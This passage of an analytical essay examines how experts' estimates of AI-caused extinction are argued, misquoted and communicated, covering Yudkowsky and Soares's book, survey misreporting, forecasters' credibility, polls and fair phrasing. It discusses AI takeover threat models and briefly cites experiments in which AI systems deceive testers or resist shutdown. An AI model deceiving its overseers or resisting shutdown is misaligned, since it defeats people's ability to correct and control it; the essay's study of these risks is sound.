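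Axios calls the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but considers it reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. METR's later estimate of Anthropic's progress gives some outside support to one part of the warning, Hubinger's statement that AI systems were starting to improve AI faster than the company had expected. But METR's figures concern the speed of research and can't show that the resulting systems would try to harm anyone.

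### "Everyone dies" and "one chance in ten"

Some people who warn of catastrophe are almost certain that superintelligence would kill us. Others think it probably wouldn't, but consider even a modest probability intolerable. Journalists call both groups "doomers", although the two groups make different claims, which need different evidence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known case for near certainty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that companies grow AI systems through training, and so can't precisely choose a system's goals. They point out that evolution shaped humans to pass on their genes, and humans then invented contraception. In their view, a superintelligence with accidental goals would use the Earth's resources to pursue them, and everyone would die as a side effect even if it weren't hostile to them, leaving no engineers to learn from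 the failure.

Soares's claim is conditional on someone building superintelligence, which he campaigns to prevent. He can therefore be nearly certain that it would kill us and still hope that we will live.

The book has critics even among people who take the danger seriously. The philosopher William MacAskill considered the analogy with evolution weak. He also objected that the book assumes a sudden leap in AI's abilities and confuses misalignment in general with catastrophic misalignment. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon, puts the probability of doom at 25 per cent. According to Shapira in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, Turner nevertheless rejects much of Yudkowsky's reasoning and thinks technical alignment work is going better than expected. Xing calls the appeal to an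 unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving", which he thinks is fine in a debate but no basis for legislation.

Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, says that making a computer spring to life is such a profound experience that it seduces programmers into expecting limitless progress. He may be right about some of them, but people can be seduced into believing something true, so his psychological explanation is not an argument against the book's conclusion.

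Some arithmetic shows how much more evidence near certainty requires. Suppose that somebody has built a superintelligence. For it to kill everyone, it must have goals that conflict with human survival, people must fail to correct or contain it, and it must be capable of killing us all. If the three steps are equally likely, each one given that the previous ones have happened, then a 95 per cent chance of extinction requires each to have a probability of about 98 per cent:

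0.983 × 0.983 × 0.983 ≈ 0.95.

A 10 per cent chance requires only about 46 per cent for each:

0.464 × 0.464 × 0.464 ≈ 0.10.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to show that every hopeful possibility is very unlikely. A single good reason for optimism at any step, such as a decent chance that training will produce harmless goals, would defeat their claim of near certainty. Hubinger needs to show only that none of the steps is far-fetched. Experiments in which AI systems deceive their testers or resist being shut down support his case much more than the book's, because they show that systems sometimes behave badly but not that they nearly always will.

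Yudkowsky has objected to arithmetic of this kind, pointing out that people can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and forgetting that there may be other routes to the same result. This gives sceptics a reason to distrust low estimates reached this way, but the book still needs positive evidence for its very high estimate.

People who call a 10 per cent risk intolerable need more than the estimate to show it. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, which nobody would accept from an airline. However, engineers can calculate the risk of flying from millions of flights, while a researcher who says 10 per cent may simply be very uncertain. Passengers can also choose another aircraft, whereas if one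 AI company stops, its competitors may carry on, and if they all stop, people may have to wait longer for new medical treatments. Whether the risk is tolerable therefore depends on how much a particular precaution would reduce it and what people would give up for it. The comparison is more persuasive about consent, because passengers agree to board, while most of the world's population has never been asked whether they accept the risk from AI.

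Christiano's position, as given in Christiano and Wiblin, lies between the two. He thinks that if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50%. He expects precautions to lower the risk but thinks it will remain exceptionally high. To support this, he has to show that takeover is about as likely as not when companies rush and that slowing down would help, but not that survival is nearly impossible. A flaw in the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* therefore would not by itself refute Christiano or Hubinger.

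### Misquoting the experts

People on both sides also misreport what experts have said. In November 2026, Aaron Scher told TVW that the median researcher sees roughly a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all", but he left out that AI Impacts' question also covered disempowerment. Extinction alone can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment, so if respondents answered consistently, the median for "kills us all" is between 0 and 10 per cent. Scher presented the highest possible value as the result.

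The title of Karanam's article suggests that AI researchers are not concerned about the existential threat. This is the opposite mistake, because the University College London team asked researchers only for their greatest worry. Few homeowners would name fire as their greatest worry about their house, but most of them pay for fire insurance. The 3.4 per cent of researchers who named existential risk are therefore a minimum for the share who are concerned about it, and the true share could be many times higher.

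Karanam is more careful further down, where she writes that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI, and that nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned misuse, malicious use, overuse or uncritical use. The survey supports her statement that most researchers were not preoccupied with the apocalypse. Her title is the less accurate of the two misquotations, because Scher's 10 per cent came from a question about extinction, while the University College London team never asked whether researchers were concerned about it.

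Hubinger's estimate also changed when it was reported. He wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. In a summary above its article, the L.A. Times wrote that Anthropic's researchers put the chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade" at more than 10 per cent. This combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline, which is about six years earlier and for which Coxon gave no probability.

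Sceptics misquoted Hubinger as well. In the title of his essay, Newport accused Anthropic of threatening to kill billions of people, and he wrote that its engineers had declared they have no interest in stopping. Hubinger had said that the company was trying its best and was not clearly on track to solve the problem, which is an alarming admission but not a threat.

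## What does overstatement cost, and how can expert opinion be stated fairly?

The usual argument against exaggerating the risk of extinction is that it backfires, though someone who sincerely fears extinction may think a little exaggeration is forgivable if it makes people pay attention. Failed predictions make a speaker less credible, and people who have stopped trusting a speaker will ignore the next warning, even if it is a good one. Confident claims about doom also take attention away from better-supported claims, such as those about fraud or cyberattacks. Similarly, AI funding collapsed twice after researchers promised too much about what AI could do. But a warning of extinction is an unusual kind of prediction, and each step of the argument that exaggeration backfires needs its own evidence.

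### What survival does to a forecaster's reputation

Suppose that one person gives a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, and a rival gives 1 per cent. Ten years later, everyone is alive. The first person gave this outcome a probability of 90 per cent and the rival gave it 99 per cent. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a listener should multiply the odds that the first person had the better estimate:

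0.90 / 0.99 ≈ 0.91.

A listener who began by trusting both equally should now favour the rival very slightly, by 52 to 48. Higher estimates cost much more:

| Speaker's estimate for the decade | Likelihood ratio against the rival | Listener's trust in the speaker (50% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.01 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.91 | 48% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 34% |
| 70% | 0.30 | 23% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 5% |

If a decade passes safely, Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10 per cent" within that time therefore loses little credibility, whereas a forecast of near certainty by a set date loses almost all of it once that date passes. Many of the highest estimates have no date or depend on conditions. Irving's *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) sets no deadline for his 50 per cent estimate, so a safe decade would be only weak evidence against it. The 70 per cent estimate in *Will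 AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so nobody can test it if either happens.

The calculation has a peculiar limit. If AI did kill everyone, the person who said 10 per cent would beat the rival by ten to one, but nobody would be left to notice. For ordinary forecasts, such gains make up for the losses. If the rival's 1 per cent is correct, the average ratio is

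0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.91 ≈ 1.

People can check a forecast of extinction only if they have survived. A reputation for worrying about extinction can therefore only decline, even if the worry is justified, while someone who put the risk at zero gains a little every decade. The decline is slow for a person who repeats an estimate of 10 per cent every ten years. After five decades without extinction, the ratio of that person's reputation to that of someone who said zero is still about 0.62.

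Real listeners are less careful. Many hear "10 per cent" as a prediction of doom, and many treat everyone who worries about AI as a single group. Suppose half the group said 10 per cent, half said 95, and a listener can't tell them apart. The group's average probability for a safe decade is 47.5 per cent, so its ratio is 0.48, and after such a decade the listener's trust in all of them falls to about 32 per cent. The moderate half loses far more trust than it would have alone. People who give modest estimates therefore have a practical reason to object when others claim to be certain.

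Credibility can also fall before any forecast has failed. *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovene version of Lovely's article for MIT Technology Review, reports that after the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in 2025, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed the notion of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that was now effectively disproved. One product launch can't refute a forecast about the following decade. The episode supports the claim that losing credibility hurts, but it also shows that careful wording protects a speaker only in part.

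### False alarms and admitted uncertainty

Weather services issue enough warnings for researchers to study the effects of frequent false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004. They found that where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, a tornado would be expected to kill 12 to 29 per cent more people and injure 14 to 32 per cent more. The most likely explanation is that people who have heard many false warnings are slower to take shelter, although the study compared places rather than following individuals.

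We should be careful about applying this to AI. People have to act on a tornado warning at once, and they know within the hour whether it was false. A forecast of a 10 per cent chance over a decade can't fail so obviously. The closest equivalent in AI is a series of short deadlines. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Coxon told the BBC in September 2026 that the danger could come in two years in the worst case, and in six months to a year in one scenario with swarms of AI agents. He presented these as bad cases, not as his best guess, but people may remember only the dates. The tornado study gives some reason to expect that fewer people will listen to the next warning if several such dates pass without disaster.

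Speakers could reduce this danger by admitting how uncertain they are, unless the admission makes people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments on this question, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. The experiments did not concern forecasts as disputed as those about extinction, and a range from 1 to 25 per cent may well reduce trust more. Still, the result favours stating the range over saying vaguely that experts are unsure.

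### Do stories about extinction distract people?

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings divert attention from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated AI's dangers and benefits.

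The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a possible sign of distraction. But this result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of that experiment, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

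This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make individuals stop caring about present harms. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and governments. A person can worry about two things at once, but a front page has room for only one main story, and a parliament has only so many days to debate AI. Questioning people straight after they have read some headlines can't measure whether one issue crowds out another in the press or in parliament.

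Extinction may be a poor subject for a campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about it have not produced lasting public engagement. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection between such messages and their own lives. Their message test with 1,063 people supported the idea that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. The researchers work in advocacy, so they have an interest in knowing what works but also in promoting their own approach. They also wrote before the warnings of September 2026, which reached a far larger audience than earlier ones.

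### An evening at Harvard

A survey at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 suggests that a longer and more personal presentation can change people's minds. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then spent about 35 minutes discussing objections with the physicist Greg Kestin and 13 minutes answering questions from the audience. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the survey before and after the event.

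*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range. The mean rose by less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most respondents did not change their answer, and of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

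The audience was self-selected, and some may have felt pressure to answer as the speaker hoped. The study had no control group and no later survey to check whether the change lasted. Soares co-wrote the study of his own talk. Everyone heard the same speaker, so we can't tell whether someone arguing for a 10 per cent risk would have persuaded more people or fewer.

After an hour of discussion, people's confidence in their own estimates rose by an average of 0.30 on a scale of one to five, and by 0.80 among those who had known little beforehand. The discussion made these newcomers feel much surer about a question on which specialists remain deeply divided. One-sided advocacy can do this harm even when the speaker doesn't intend it.

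### What the public believes

Many Americans already rate the danger higher than most AI researchers do. In October 2025, 53 per cent of 1,770 adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles. In the 2024 ESPAI, only 26 per cent of researchers put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 25 per cent or more.

Later polls asked different questions. Politico polled 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September 2026 about levels of risk. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, a total of 63 per cent. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The figures of 53, 63 and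 73 per cent should not be read as a rising trend, because people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely. Quinnipiac University also asked whether AI will do more harm than good in daily life, and the answers had hardly changed since March, despite the warnings of September.

Stated policy preferences also depend on the answers a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered more choices, and 30 per cent of its respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

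SmarterArticles, a blog, argues that such beliefs have little effect on what people do. About 300 people joined a London protest in February 2026 that organisers called the largest ever held about AI safety. The blog also cites AI's absence from a Gallup poll of Americans' worries, but Gallup chose the poll's 16 topics, so that absence tells us little about the respondents. The small protest is better evidence that believing extinction is possible does not by itself make people act, and that strengthening the belief might not help.

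Research on climate change suggests that telling people what experts think may help only modestly. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told some of their 10,527 participants how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message greatly improved people's knowledge of the consensus, but it only slightly increased their belief in climate change and their worry about it, and it did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that scientists also agree climate change is a crisis made no difference.

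Climate campaigners can correct people who underestimate how much scientists agree. AI campaigners cannot report similar agreement about extinction, and an accurate message could push opinion in both directions, alarming people who thought no serious researcher was worried and reassuring some of the 53 per cent who consider destruction likely.

### The case for speaking strongly

The philosopher Huw Price thinks we should worry more about wrongly dismissing a catastrophe than about wrongly warning of one. He borrows an example from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many patients who turn out to be fine as possible heart attack victims, because missing a real heart attack is much worse. Courts accept the opposite error and let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks we should treat a risk to all of humanity the way emergency rooms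 treat a possible heart attack, and require much stronger proof from people who want to set the risk aside than from people who want to take it seriously.

He also recalls the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. NASA officials attacked their advice, and managers at the engineers' company overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

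The Challenger disaster is a strong argument for listening to unwelcome warnings, but it gives little support for exaggerating them. The engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order" months earlier, and he and his colleagues argued for hours the night before the launch. Their warnings were forceful and accurate, but they lost because other people had the power to ignore them. A more frightening memo probably would not have saved the crew, though an independent safety board might have.

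An obvious objection to Price is that his argument would let anyone stop anything by imagining a large enough disaster, however improbable. He replies that experts' estimates for AI are far from tiny. They are, but we have little reason to consider them accurate. Delaying AI also has greater downsides than delaying Challenger would have had, since the launch could have waited for warmer weather.

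Cautious speakers can mislead as well. Coxon claims that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and then "express fear privately", according to International Business Times. If he is right, those executives' public statements understate what they believe, and a government that relies on them will prepare too little. Waiting for experts to agree may also take too long. Bengio has said that climate change left decades to respond and that AI may not. The evidence that would convince every AI researcher might be a system people can no longer stop, which is the problem Irving describes in his title.

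These are good reasons to speak early and plainly and to act before experts agree, but not to claim more certainty than the evidence supports. By Price's own principle, even a small chance of extinction is enough to require action, so nobody needs to exaggerate the chance. A researcher can say, "I think there is a one-in-ten chance that this kills everyone, and I find that horrifying." This expresses as much alarm as a prediction of certain doom, and ten years without a catastrophe would do little to discredit it.

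### Policies that suit both 1 and 20 per cent

A government that does not know whether the chance of extinction is 1 or 20 per cent can look for measures that are worthwhile either way. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk would lower a 1 per cent risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 20 per cent risk by 2 points. The government should adopt it if it costs less than the smaller reduction is worth, and reject it if it costs more than the larger reduction is worth. The dispute between experts matters only for measures whose costs lie in between.

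Besides compulsory reporting, a 1 per cent risk of extinction would probably justify measures such as independent testing, better security against the theft of AI models and advance planning for a possible slowdown. Most of these also help against cyberattacks and misuse, so they would be useful even if the risk of extinction were zero. But badly written rules may burden small companies or give a regulator too much power.

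Cost-effective precautions may not be enough. Even with them in place, the Delphi panel of Saeri and colleagues estimated that five risks each had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Many risk-governance frameworks would call that level "intolerable" and require further precautions, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. However, a catastrophe as the panel defined it could be purely financial.

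Campaigners for less demanding measures have little need to exaggerate. A politician could win support for safety standards without persuading anyone that extinction is likely. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development, and only 9 per cent opposed it. More worried about people using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 per cent).

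### Rewriting the usual sentence

"Experts say there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" is easy to remember, but nearly every part of it needs correcting. The 10% figure comes from the latest ESPAI.

The term "researchers who had published at leading AI venues" should replace "experts", because safety specialists and superforecasters gave very different answers. The sentence also needs a date, because the answers were already more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, as Portfolio points out.

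Writing that researchers "say there is a 10% chance" suggests that they agree, so the sentence has to call the figure a median and give the spread. People can easily leave out the spread when they repeat the figure, as chatbots largely did in the answers Kauk collected.

The phrase "AI kills everyone" leaves out disempowerment, and readers may wrongly assume a deadline. Journalists simplify other surveys in the same way. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reduced the Delphi panel's 24 separate estimates to a single 10 per cent chance of catastrophe.

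Finally, readers need some idea of how far to trust the sample. For a small poll, the number of respondents matters most, and Playtech rightly gives it near the start of its article on the Cybernews survey. For the ESPAI, the low response rate is the bigger problem. With these corrections, the sentence becomes:

In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers who had published at leading venues gave a median probability of 10 per cent that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The question had no deadline. The middle half of the answers ranged from 1 to 25 per cent, and only about one in ten of the people invited replied.

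This is too long for a headline or a speech. A shorter version is still accurate:

> Half of the AI researchers who answered a 2024 survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it.

A writer can move the response rate and the lack of a deadline to the next sentence. The words "or permanently disempower it" have to stay, because leaving them out misstates the question the researchers were asked.
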